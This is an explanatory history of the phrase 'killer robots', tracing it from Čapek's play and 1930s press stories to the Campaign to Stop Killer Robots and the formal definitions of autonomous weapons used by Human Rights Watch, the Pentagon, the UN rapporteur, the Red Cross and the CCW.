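# The phrase "killer robots" in the campaign against autonomous weapons: origins and history

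## From science fiction to warnings about real weapons, 1920 to 2009

"Killer robots" is the popular name for weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Lawyers and diplomats use more formal terms. The phrase owes much of its current popularity to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups launched in London in April 2013, and to Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012), published five months earlier. The report described "fully autonomous weapons that could select and engage targets without human intervention" and cited experts who thought such weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. By then the phrase had been in print for decades, mostly in headlines and not always about weapons.

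### Who decides to fire

The word "autonomous" in that definition is difficult because people use it loosely. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it often means only that a weapon is "fire and forget", so that after launch the missile finds its own way to the target. In the stronger sense, which matters here, the machine itself picks the target. Soldiers and engineers describe the difference by saying whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

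A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until someone approves. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave an example in the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility. In 2002 a Predator drone steered itself to a position above a car full of al-Qaeda suspects, but pilots 7,000 miles away decided to launch the missiles. A person is on the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can call off the attack. The US Air Force was planning for something like this in July 2009. *Call for debate on killer robots*, a BBC News report (Palmer, 2009), described its forecast for unmanned aircraft up to 2047, which had humans "monitoring the execution of decisions" more than making them. A person is out of the loop when nobody has any part in the attack after launch. Sharkey's example, in the same BBC report,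 was Israel's Harpy, a drone that dive-bombs radar systems with no human intervention.

Israel had already deployed the Harpy in 2009, three years before Human Rights Watch said killer robots were decades away. Whether the Harpy is a killer robot depends on how much a machine must choose for itself to count as autonomous, and formal definitions differ on this.

### Killing machines on the stage and in the newspapers

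The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced robots in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), in which a factory makes soulless workers of synthetic flesh and blood, who eventually revolt against people. Their name comes from *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour. Michigan Public (2025) treats the play as a thinly veiled critique of the politics of its day, and on that reading the danger came from oppressed workers. By the 1930s, according to WBHM's *A play about the revolt of human workers*, automation in car plants and elsewhere had shifted the fear from rebellious workers to machines.

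A 1932 newspaper story illustrates that fear. It came from Brighton, England, and concerned an inventor, Harry May, and his mechanical man, Alpha. In the version that ran across the United States, retold in Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)*, May put a gun in the seated robot's hand and walked across the room to set up a target. The two-ton robot stood up on its own, took a step forward, ignored shouted orders to drop the gun, and shot May through the hand. According to the papers, May said afterwards that he had always felt it would turn on him some day. Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) quotes a Louisiana editorial writer who referred to *Frankenstein*.

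The gun probably went off by accident while May was loading it or fitting it into the robot's hand, giving him a minor burn. Slate and Gizmodo both settle on this account. The direct evidence is thin, since Gizmodo counted only one newspaper that printed the tamer version, and even that paper's headline was "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented". But the robot's design makes the dramatic version hard to believe. Time's *Science* column described Alpha when May later showed it at Macy's department store in New York. Its feet were bolted to the floor, wires ran from it to control cabinets behind a curtain, and its conversation came from 20 or 30 recordings on wax cylinders. It could stand up, raise an arm and pull a trigger when May told it to. Slate attributes the public's readiness to believe the story to the Depression, when a quarter of American workers were losing their jobs and the robot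 was a convenient symbol of whatever had taken them.

Newspapers also used "robot" for actual weapons with nobody on board, a sense that had little to do with either Čapek or Alpha. United Press Association's *New War Horror*, a cable printed in New Zealand in April 1930, relayed a *Daily Mail* story about a giant crewless bomber controlled by a "clockwork brain". When Germany sent flying bombs against southern England in 1944, the press called those robots too. Auckland Star's *Robots Shot Down* (1944) reported that "a number of robots were shot down". These machines followed a course that people had set beforehand and did not select targets.

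### The exact words

It is unknown who coined the phrase "killer robots", and dates for first uses in this field are provisional. Internet Archive (2021) reported that even "robot" was three years older in print than lexicographers had thought, because they had overlooked the English subtitle on the title page of the first edition of *R.U.R.*

An early dated example of the full phrase is a *Newsweek* headline of 25 June 1984, though older ones may well turn up. *Birth of the Killer Robots* (Rogers, 1984) described the Prowler, a robotic sentry like a miniature tank, which a Colorado company had just completed in prototype with two machine guns and a grenade launcher. Buyers could specify whether it would need permission from a remote human before it opened fire. The company's marketing coordinator did not foresee a lethal Prowler in the United States. He said that if there was one, there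 would always be "a human required in the loop", but that some other countries did not have the same scruples. The article thus already distinguished between weapons that need human permission to fire and weapons that do not, which became the central distinction in the later campaign. The phrase "killer robots" appears only in the headline, which at a magazine is usually an editor's work. Rogers himself wrote of "armed robots" and "robot sentries".

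*The Terminator* reached American cinemas that October, four months after the *Newsweek* story. In James Cameron's film, an artificial intelligence called Skynet, at war with humanity, sends a machine in human form back in time to kill a woman. Journalists cannot have taken the phrase from the film, since the *Newsweek* story came first, but the film gave them an image to go with it, and the two have been hard to separate since. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, was still complaining of "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet" in an interview for the New York Times article *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*.

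The computer scientists who opposed military artificial intelligence in the 1980s gave their work sober titles that did not include the phrase "killer robots". One large target was the Strategic Computing Program, through which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for work on machines such as a self-driving battlefield vehicle. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* lists what he published against such projects between 1985 and 1987, including a long chapter called "The Strategic Computing Program". *Byte*, a computing magazine, ran a piece by Phil Lemmons in January 1985 titled "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility". Stanford University's *Bibliography* on the subject has eighteen entries, most of them from the 1980s and early 1990s, and only the *Newsweek* title contains the word "killer". Titles are weak evidence of what these critics wrote in the text itself,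 and weaker evidence of what they said in meetings.

### A killer robot that was not a weapon

Where the phrase "killer robot" did catch on in computing, it referred to industrial accidents, since factory robots had by then killed people. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) describes two of these deaths. In 1979 a one-ton robot struck and killed Robert Williams after he climbed into a storage rack to speed up the work, and in 1981 Kenji Urada was killed by a robot at Kawasaki Heavy Industries.

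Richard Epstein, who taught at West Chester University in Pennsylvania, wrote *The Case of the Killer Robot* (1989, 1994), a fictional scenario of about 70 pages, to bring computer ethics into software engineering courses. In it, an assembly-line robot called Robbie CX30 begins to swing its arm wildly and crushes its operator, Bart Matthews, against a wall. The robot fails because its programmer, Randy Samuels, misread dots as bars over the symbols in three formulas for the arm's motion, so the program used averages where it needed derivatives (rates of change). A prosecutor charges Samuels with manslaughter.

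Robbie has no target, and nobody meant it to hurt anyone. Epstein tells the story mostly through invented newspaper articles, whose reporters write "killer robot", usually in quotation marks, so the phrase was already something of a joke about the press. Students first read about one guilty programmer, but later articles show that many others at the company contributed to the death. Managers had warned that "heads would roll" if the project missed its deadline, an employee had faked software tests, and a professor thinks that a badly designed interface was a main cause.

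### Sparrow's title

In a 2007 paper, Sparrow asked much the same question about a weapon and reached the opposite answer, that there may be nobody to blame. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns will do things they could neither control nor predict. Blaming them, he argued, would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer took a risk in sending the aircraft out, as an artillery officer does with shells that may land off target, but if the machine really chose, the officer would be answering for a choice he did not make. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow held that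 a war is just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The argument applies only to machines that are too independent for their commanders to control but not developed enough to be moral persons. Sparrow compared them to child soldiers. He granted that existing weapons were far less independent than this, and that requiring human approval for every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a while. He did not expect that rule to last, because combat was becoming too fast for human reactions and an enemy could jam the link between the weapon and its overseer.

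Sparrow's argument does not depend on the words "killer robots". After the title he used them only once, to admit that the idea might seem "somewhat farfetched — something out of science fiction", and then described cruise missiles, torpedoes and drones under the heading of "autonomous weapon systems". But he chose the phrase himself as the title of a serious work on real weapons, whereas magazines had usually added it to other authors' articles.

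### Sharkey and the headline writers

Sharkey reached a far larger public. British viewers knew him as the chief judge on *Robot Wars*, a BBC programme in which home-made machines fought one another. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he said that he had learned of the military plans early in 2007 and had then spent six months reading US Air Force documents. This research first reached general readers in The Guardian's *Robot wars are a reality* (August 2007), whose headline recalled the television show. The arrival of the first armed ground robots in Iraq prompted the article. Sharkey warned of a world in which "robots decide who, where and when to kill", said that these machines were "not bright enough to be called stupid", and called for international legislation and a code of ethics.

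Sharkey's version in the Scientists for Global Responsibility newsletter repeats much of this at greater length and is the best place to see his vocabulary. He wrote "armed robots", "robot warriors", "autonomous robots" and "autonomous robot weapons", but never "killer robots". He argued that it was policymakers whose idea of artificial intelligence belonged to "science fiction and myth", because they supposed that a machine could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. His counter-example was a child in a war zone who points her ice cream at a robot to share it and gets shot.

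On 27 February 2008 Sharkey spoke at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, and several outlets soon reported his warning. His university's press release was titled *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), but the word "killer" appears only in that heading. In the text, Sharkey's quoted remarks are about "autonomous robot weapons", which he thought terrorists could soon copy because a small drone with satellite guidance and an autopilot cost about £250. Reuters' *Killer robots pose threat* (2008) used the same quotations, but its opening sentence, written by the agency, said killer robots could become the weapon of choice for militants. The Sheffield *Star*'s report, reproduced in Classroom Robotics' *Warrior Robots?* (2008), described "TERMINATOR-style robot warriors" stalking the earth. Discover's *Killer Military Robots Gaining Independence*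 kept the press release's phrase "killer military robots". *AI prof* (2008), a piece making fun of Sharkey on the British technology site The Register, called the story a "robopocalypse warning" about "killbots".

This was only partly distortion. Sharkey was talking about robots that decide whom to kill, and "killer robots" is a fair if lurid abbreviation of that. But a reader who came away from the *Star* with *The Terminator* in mind had learned roughly the opposite of what he believed. He told Times Higher Education that the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not super-intelligent robots taking over the world.

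Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* reported Sharkey's warning without using the word "killer". It also included two things that the shorter stories left out. The first was Sharkey's proposal for a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules that protect non-combatants. The second was the view of a sceptic, the missile specialist Dennis Gormley. Unlike The Register's writer, who doubted Sharkey on the basis of the headline alone, Gormley gave reasons. He thought that air forces would be slow to adopt anything that made pilots look obsolete, and that no terrorist group could convert a kit aeroplane into a flying bomb.

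Sharkey, however, was partly responsible for this. In June 2009 the *Daily Telegraph* printed an article under his name titled "March of the killer robots", which Moral Machines' *Sharkey on Killer Robots in the Daily Telegraph* (2009) noted at the time. An editor may well have written the title. But Times Higher Education reported that summer that he was "clearly keen to catch people's attention" and had deliberately courted the media because of the military's use of unmanned vehicles to kill.

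After Sharkey briefed journalists in London that August, the coverage followed the same pattern as the year before. Palmer's BBC report has "killer robots" in the headline and "autonomous military robots" in the first sentence. TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* used "an artificially intelligent killer robot" in paraphrasing Sharkey, just above a quotation in which he said "robots that can decide where to kill, who to kill and when to kill". Palmer also asked the defence contractor QinetiQ, where Nigel Mills replied that complete autonomy was incompatible with British rules of engagement and that the company was not working on it.

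### The committee at Sheffield

In September 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow met at Sheffield with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund, and Peter Asaro, an American philosopher. The four had been reading one another's papers, and one of them took part electronically. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that the group found they shared a concern about armed unmanned systems, which had been part of American military planning since the early 2000s, although governments had not discussed the ethical and humanitarian problems with one another. The four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

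The founding text, ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), runs to a few lines. It calls for urgent international discussion of an arms control regime for military robots and proposes five matters for it to consider:

- the risk that these systems make armed conflict more likely;
- a ban on developing, deploying and using "armed autonomous unmanned systems";
- limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
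- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a ban on robot weapons in space.

The statement does not use the phrase "killer robots", although two of the four founders had published under that name. Its closest wording is the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The phrase would have been too narrow anyway, since the third item concerns weapons that a person controls, and the nuclear item also covers remotely controlled systems. The founders may also have been wary of the phrase. In their 2013 editorial, they advised anyone writing on robotic weapons to "proceed with great care" when borrowing ideas from science fiction.

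Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009) announced ICRAC by suggesting that characters from *Battlestar Galactica* and *Terminator* might agree with it. Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached ICRAC early on, as Altmann and colleagues recount, but a group of non-governmental organisations did not decide to form a coalition against autonomous weapons until October 2012.

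## Why disarmament groups avoided the phrase and then adopted it, 2009 to 2013

Three years passed between ICRAC's founding and the decision to form a coalition, although many of the people who made that decision had already helped win treaties against other weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter attributed much of the delay to science fiction. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, she interviewed leading campaigners in depth and attended the campaign's main events as a participant observer. She wrote that international relations scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and policy but rarely explored it with observational data.

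Carpenter found that from 2007 to 2010, large human rights and disarmament organisations declined to take up autonomous weapons because the subject sounded like science fiction. Her account is consistent with an August 2010 UN document in which Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that lethal robotic technologies raised serious concerns "almost entirely unexamined by human rights or humanitarian actors". Human Rights Watch, which was one of those actors, quoted the remark two years later.

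Disarmament groups had sensible reasons to avoid the phrase. Human Rights Watch investigates abuses and exposes the people responsible, so its influence depends on governments and journalists believing what it publishes. It had no victims of autonomous weapons to interview, and as late as 2012 it held that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Such an organisation could lose credibility by campaigning against something most people knew from films.

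A few groups and individuals spoke up early. *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' own timeline, records that before ICRAC existed, the British group Landmine Action supported a treaty against machines that make their own targeting decisions. In April 2011 Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, called in an academic journal for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". A month later the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi published a report on armed drones and robots. The people involved soon formed the core of a campaign, though these early efforts did not yet amount to one.

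### What changed

Carpenter gives three reasons for the change: people were dying in drone strikes, governments were showing off new robotic weapons, and campaigners changed how they dealt with science fiction.

Drones are less closely connected to autonomous weapons than they appear, because a person decides when a drone fires. But drones had made killing by uncrewed machines ordinary news, and Human Rights Watch presented them as the first stage of a larger development. It put US military spending on researching, buying, operating and maintaining unmanned systems at about $6 billion a year. Readers who knew about Predator strikes in Pakistan could easily picture the same aircraft without a remote pilot.

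New weapons gave campaigners concrete examples and made it harder to dismiss the whole subject as fantasy. In 2010, South Korea began testing armed sentry robots, which cost $200,000 each, on its border with the North. They could detect a person two miles away in daylight but needed a human command to fire. An engineering magazine had reported that the sentry also had an automatic mode, and Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the South Korean government had later removed statements about that mode from its websites. Britain unveiled a prototype of the Taranis combat aircraft the same year, and in 2012 the US Navy repeatedly tested the X-47B, an aircraft meant to land itself on a carrier. Officials or manufacturers still said that a person supervised each of these systems, so none was a killer robot in the strict sense.

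The third change was tactical. Campaigners had worried that any mention of science fiction would discredit them, but now they admitted the association at the start of a conversation and moved quickly to the substance. Some people were still uncomfortable with the association. In a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Sharkey blamed misunderstandings about military robots partly on a "mythical narrative from science fiction and the media". He thought it was even more dangerous that military researchers described robots in human terms. Within a year he was a principal spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

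### Two ways to ask for a ban

Two organisations published calls for a ban in 2012, and they handled the problem of science fiction differently.

The first was Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Its staff had a background in humanitarian disarmament, in which non-governmental groups campaign to ban weapons because of the harm they do to people. Thomas Nash had coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions until 2011, and Richard Moyes had been its co-chair. In March 2012 Nash, Moyes and Matthew Bolton published "Ban Autonomous Armed Robots", a statement that called for a ban on military systems able to select and attack targets autonomously. It also responded directly to the objection that such weapons were science fiction. Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* described the group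 as the first non-governmental organisation to call for an international ban. That is true only on a narrow reading, because Landmine Action had already supported a treaty and ICRAC's first workshop, in Berlin, had made a similar call.

The second call came from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on 19 November 2012. Their report, *Losing Humanity* (2012), had the subtitle *The Case against Killer Robots* and a cartoon on the cover. The phrase made the subject sound like fiction, an impression Article 36 had tried to reduce.

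The report behind the cover was a conventional legal document of 50 pages. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who worked for both organisations, researched and wrote it with two Harvard students. She argued mainly that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war, because those laws require human judgment. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and when fighters don't wear uniforms, soldiers often have to work out what someone intends. Docherty gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person running at it and two more with weapons.

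The second rule she examined was proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An autonomous aircraft that correctly identified an enemy commander in a city might still have to weigh his importance against the danger to a school bus that had just turned into the street. The third rule was military necessity. A robot sentry that had shot an intruder once would have to judge whether he was still a threat, badly wounded or faking injury, and might shoot him again needlessly. Docherty also cited the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which weapons must respect the "dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers them.

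Docherty considered the best-known technical answer, from the roboticist Ronald Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would first check whether the law forbade an attack and whether orders required it, and then calculate whether the likely damage was proportionate. A weapon would fire only if the attack passed both stages. Arkin thought it was too early to know whether this would work. Docherty objected that the relevant judgments could not be reduced to a calculation, and that even a very intelligent machine would be unable to understand people and show mercy.

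Two further arguments did not depend on the laws of war. The first was that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, so a dictator would prefer robots that could not refuse. The second was that leaders might go to war more easily if they risked no soldiers of their own. On the question of who could be blamed, Docherty largely followed Sparrow's 2007 paper, but she also considered lawsuits against the manufacturer, which she thought unrealistic for civilians left poor or displaced by war.

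Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic asked states to ban the development, production and use of autonomous weapons by treaty and in national law, and to start reviewing any technology that could lead to them. They also asked roboticists to draw up a professional code of conduct. The treaty ban was the radical request because it would apply to weapons that nobody had yet built. Human Rights Watch had a precedent in mind, as it had worked for the 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons.

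### The title and the text

The phrase "killer robots" occurs twice in the main text of the report, both times in quotation marks in the summary. Everywhere else Docherty wrote "fully autonomous weapons" or simply "robots". Her footnote on the phrase cites a telephone interview with Sharkey in September 2012 and Armin Krishnan's 2009 book *Killer Robots*. So the phrase reached Human Rights Watch at least partly through academics who had been using it for years.

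The publicity followed the same division. Human Rights Watch (2012) used "killer robots" in the headline of its press release, but in the text it wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", which were "sometimes called 'killer robots'". That wording slightly played down its own use of the name, which was also on the report's cover. Harvard repeated the sentence from the press release almost word for word in *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*.

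Mary Wareham, the advocacy director of Human Rights Watch's arms division and the campaign's first coordinator, was franker in 2014. She told Rose Eveleth, in an article for *The Atlantic* that Nextgov reposted as *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?*, that they had put the phrase in their title "to be provocative and get attention", which she called "shameless campaigning and advocacy". She added that they were trying to focus on real problems and that "killer robots seemed to be a good way to begin the dialogue". This is the tactic Carpenter described. Wareham was speaking almost two years later, when the title had plainly worked. She may have made the decision sound more calculated than it was, but campaigners don't usually invent motives like this for themselves.

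She also mentioned a second advantage, that "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot". A diplomat can defend "autonomy in weapons systems" with less embarrassment than "killer robots", and a government that objects to the latter phrase must first explain why its weapons are something else.

Journalists took up the phrase and its science-fiction imagery. AFP's story, Smith's *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (2012), began with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people without permission from their human handlers" and ran with a photograph of the X-47B. Article 36 had expected at least some commentators to dismiss the concern as scaremongering, and noted with some surprise that the coverage dealt mainly with the arguments. Two days after the rights group's report appeared, the US Department of Defense issued its first policy directive on autonomous weapons, which made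 it harder to dismiss the subject as imaginary.

### Naming the campaign

Seven organisations had already founded the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, a month before the report. Soon afterwards, representatives of 40 groups at a summit in the same city committed themselves to act on the issue. The date of the coalition's name is less clear. According to its later histories, the seven agreed on a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" at that first meeting. Article 36, writing closer to the time, described only a decision to build an international campaign for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the public announcement came in February 2013. The name may therefore be older than the report's title or a consequence of it.

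The partners argued about the name and the logo. Article 36's own recommendations show why a disarmament specialist might have had doubts about the name. Article 36 advised campaigners not to limit the issue to lethal force, as the word "killer" does. It also warned against concentrating on very sophisticated systems, because simple ones might arrive sooner and be just as bad, but "robot" suggests something advanced. Finally, it advised opponents of the weapons not to rely too heavily on claims about what robots could never do, a warning that applies to parts of *Losing Humanity* as well as to the name.

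Article 36 nevertheless adopted the phrase. It published the paper *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* thirteen months after "Ban Autonomous Armed Robots" and four days before the campaign's launch.

Nine organisations sat on the steering committee by that time. Besides Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and ICRAC, they were:

- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams had founded with five other laureates;
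- the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation working to eliminate nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction;
- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom;
- IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan.

Several of the disarmament groups had campaigned together against landmines or cluster munitions. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada said the lesson of the landmine ban was not to wait for a global crisis before acting. With landmines, campaigners could show the public people who had lost limbs. A campaign against future weapons had no victims to show, so a memorable name was more useful to it than to the earlier campaigns.

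### The London launch

The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013, after a day-long conference for 60 people from 33 organisations. Williams and Sharkey were the best-known speakers. The campaign also brought a robot that was meant to be friendly, named David Wreckham as a pun on the footballer David Beckham. This allowed the campaign to get photographs without a Terminator in them, and a friendly robot was unlikely to give the impression that the campaign opposed robots in general.

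The press release *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) quoted four spokespeople, who each used a different term. Williams spoke of "autonomous weapons", Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch of "fully autonomous weapons" and Nash of "lethal autonomous robots". Only Sharkey said "killer robots", and he did so to correct the picture the phrase brings to mind. He said they were "computer-directed weapons systems", "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots", and listed ways people could hack, jam or fool them.

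The release set out four main concerns: machines would lack the judgment that the laws of war require, nobody would clearly be responsible for their actions, states would enter an arms race, and wars would become more likely. Campaigners, including Asaro, had chosen to leave out the fear that machine intelligence would take over from humanity, although it is probably the first thing that many people associate with killer robots. Sharkey and Docherty were arguing that machines understood too little to be trusted with a decision to kill, which would have been hard to combine with a warning about machines clever enough to overthrow their makers. Such a warning would also have revived the objection that had kept large organisations away until 2010.

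### One name for the public, another for diplomats

The campaign has used both "fully autonomous weapons" and "killer robots" ever since. Goose used both terms on the day of the launch. In the campaign's release, he discussed the "capability of fully autonomous weapons" and its consequences for international law. In Human Rights Watch's own release, he said that "killer robots would cross moral and legal boundaries" and that people should reject them as "repugnant to the public conscience". The second statement is livelier, but it also makes a legal argument, since "public conscience" is a phrase from the Martens Clause.

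When speaking to officials, campaigners mostly used the formal terms. In June 2013, Maya Brehm of Article 36 briefed the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisers on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). She introduced the subject as "fully autonomous weapons", with "killer robots" in brackets. When Wareham addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), she spoke of "autonomous weapons systems". Apart from the campaign's name, she used "killer robots" once, near the end, when she said that a ban was inevitable but killer robots were not.

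The campaign's website often uses the two vocabularies together. One entry in the Stop Killer Robots timeline has the heading "CCW adopts mandate to address killer robots", referring to the UN treaty body that discusses these weapons in Geneva. The text below it gives the mandate's actual subject, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Newspaper stories about Sharkey in 2008 also used "killer robots" in the headline and the technical term underneath, but on the website the campaigners wrote the headline themselves.

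They also began to state their demand in positive terms. At the launch, Nash called on the British government to require "meaningful human control over every individual attack", as IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported. Erin Hunt's *Campaigner's Kit* (2019), written for the campaign's activists, treats "killer robots" and the formal terms as names for the same weapons, and offers "meaningful human control" as a positive way to express the campaign's goal. The positive wording was useful in Geneva because a government might agree that people should control weapons without agreeing that it was building killer robots.

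In 2009, the comparison with science fiction had been a reason to avoid the subject, but campaigners grew steadily more willing to use it with the public. In February 2014, Wareham published a piece on the campaign's website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", about the remake of a film in which a company builds robotic police. That May, she wrote another for Human Rights Watch called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

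### From "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" to "Stop Killer Robots"

The coalition later shortened its name from Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to Stop Killer Robots, between late 2019 and late 2021. An old "About us" page still has the full name alongside news of a diplomatic meeting in November 2019. By 2 November 2021 Amnesty International (2021) was writing of "the Stop Killer Robots campaign". That may have been a loose reference, but the coalition's own timeline uses the short name in its entries from 2022, as does its *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

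The change was probably part of a redesign by the agency Fat Beehive. Its undated case study, *Stop Killer Robots*, describes the old brand as "dated, with a dystopian feel" and aimed only at young men such as gamers. The agency wanted to reach a wider young audience, so it introduced warmer photographs of people, brighter colours and a large full stop as a logo, alluding to the peace symbol. The redesign removed much of the science fiction from the campaign's appearance but kept "killer robots" in its name.

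## How the phrase relates to "fully autonomous weapons", AWS and LAWS

"Killer robots" has no legal definition. Between 2012 and 2026, lawyers, soldiers and diplomats used at least five formal alternatives in official documents. The definitions of these terms differ on how much human supervision a weapon can have, and how simple it can be, and still qualify. Whether weapons that armies and navies already own count as killer robots therefore depends on the definition.

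### The formal terms in order

In *Losing Humanity* (November 2012), Human Rights Watch defined robots broadly, as machines that can sense and respond according to their programming. By that definition a Predator drone is a robot, but the report did not count it as a killer robot. Docherty reserved the term "fully autonomous weapons" for weapons with no human in the loop and those whose human oversight is so limited that they effectively act on their own. She did not specify how limited the oversight had to be. The international politics blog Duck of Minerva still credited the report with clarifying the subject, because earlier critics had often failed to distinguish killer robots from drones.

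The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 followed two days later. It defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. A weapon meant to attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected is classed as semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber operations. It sets internal rules on who must approve which weapons, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying the level. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but barely changed the definition, shortening "human operator" to "operator".

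Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who had succeeded Alston as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote of "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs, in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He used the Pentagon's definition almost unchanged, adding the word "robotic", and said that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch endorsed it. This overstated their agreement, since the two disagreed about supervised weapons. Heyns was closer to Human Rights Watch. He pointed out that robots may decide in nanoseconds, leaving a supervisor no time to object, and he counted supervised weapons as LARs in effect. His term excludes automatic machines, which repeat a set response in a predictable setting.

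In November 2013 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Diplomats have used the term ever since, but it came with no definition. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2014 report on police use of the weapons, distanced itself from the term by writing of "what they refer to as lethal autonomous weapons systems". The words "emerging technologies" let a government argue that its older weapons were outside the talks. By 2023 the states still had no agreed definition. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, their group of experts concluded that year that any description of the weapons had to take account of future developments.

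The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and is unrelated to Sharkey's ICRAC, has the broadest definition. Its 2021 position defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensors trigger an attack when something matches a general target profile, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit or when. The definition omits the words "lethal" and "fully" and sets no minimum level of sophistication.

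The CCW group finally produced its own description in 2026. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, describes a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The final version is paragraph 25 of the group's report. Just before its adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated how the group understood it. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he called it a "working characterization" and stressed that it depended on what a weapon can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

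The South Korean border sentry, for example, reportedly has an automatic mode. Under a test based on purpose, a government could exempt the sentry by declaring that it did not intend to use that mode. A test based on capability would still cover the sentry because it could operate in that mode.

In den Bosch also dealt with weapons whose users have partly chosen the target. If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a munition against it, they have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they only program the munition to search for tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The distinction closely resembles the one the Pentagon drew in 2012.

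### Five weapons

The table applies these definitions to five weapons. The sources seldom classify particular weapons, so most of the entries are interpretations of the wording. The 2013 CCW mandate has no column because it contains no definition.

| Weapon | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Pentagon, 2012 and 2023 | Heyns, 2013 | Red Cross, 2021 | CCW group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | No | No | No |
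| Anti-vehicle mine | Probably not | No (exempt) | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Borderline | Yes | Borderline | Yes | Probably yes |
| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Terminator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone excludes the drone because a person decides when it fires. Under the CCW text, the same aircraft would no longer be excluded if it also had a mode for attacking by itself.

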